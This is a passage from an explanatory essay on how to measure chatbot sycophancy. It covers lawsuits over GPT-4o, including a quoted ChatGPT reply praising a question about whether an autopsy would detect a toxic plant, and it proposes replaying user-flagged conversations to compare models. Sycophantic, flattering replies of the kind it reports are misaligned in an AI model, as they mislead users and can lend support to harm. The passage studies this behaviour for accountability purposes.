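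Lawsuits are harder to fabricate than user reports, but their timing and wording depend on legal strategy. Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports that two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, alleging that the company had released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". A chart of filings would show a sudden jump that day, although the events had taken place over many months. In an interview in *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026), the psychiatrist Joe Pierre says that lawyers are now advertising for more clients. The advertising may bring forward people with real injuries who would otherwise have stayed silent, but it still makes lawsuits more likely for the same amount of harm.

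Lawyers also choose which lines to quote. James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife explore ways to poison him, quotes its reply when asked whether an autopsy could detect a toxic plant: "This is a critical question, and you're asking it for exactly the right reason." Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against his wife for lack of evidence. The reply is a striking example of unearned praise, but one screenshot can't show how ChatGPT behaved in the rest of the conversation. Reporters who read the full record, as they did in the Wan case, can provide some of that context.

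In-app feedback may be the best of these channels, because it comes within seconds and is attached to the exact reply. Anthropic built its stress test from conversations that users had shared this way. But only the company can read the feedback, and it could reduce the number of complaints without changing the model, by moving the feedback button into a menu or asking users to fill in a form.

### A rate that allows comparison

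A developer could avoid most of these problems by replaying the same complaints on every new model. OpenAI already does something similar for factual errors, testing new models on conversations in which users flagged a mistake. For sycophancy, the developer would first count how many in every million conversations users flagged as too flattering or agreeable during a reference month. It would then draw a fixed sample of the flagged conversations, have each model write a new reply at the point where the user objected, and grade all the replies the same way.

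Suppose users flagged 40 conversations per million, and the developer replays 2,000 of them. The old model flatters the user again in 70% of cases and the new one in 35%. The estimated rate for the new model is then

40 × 35/70 = 20 per million conversations.

With samples of this size, the margin of error is a little over one per million. The conversations are the same for both models, so user growth, sudden publicity or a relocated button can't affect the comparison.

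Rerunning the old model corrects for failures that happened by chance, but as with Anthropic's stress test, a sample of only the old model's failures would still favor the new model somewhat. The developer could reduce this bias by adding newly flagged conversations after each release and testing both models on those too. It should also keep a second sample of conversations that users flagged as cold or needlessly critical. If the rate of sycophantic replies falls in the first sample while the rate of cold or needlessly critical replies rises in the second, the developer has probably overcorrected.

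People seldom flag flattery they enjoy, so the rate would mostly measure flattery that annoyed someone. A random sample of unflagged advice conversations, replayed and graded in the same way, would capture some of the rest. An outside group should choose both samples and check the grading, because otherwise the company would control every number in the calculation. Even then, 2,000 conversations would be unlikely to include anything as rare as the events in the lawsuits, and outsiders would still depend on families, reporters and courts to learn about those.
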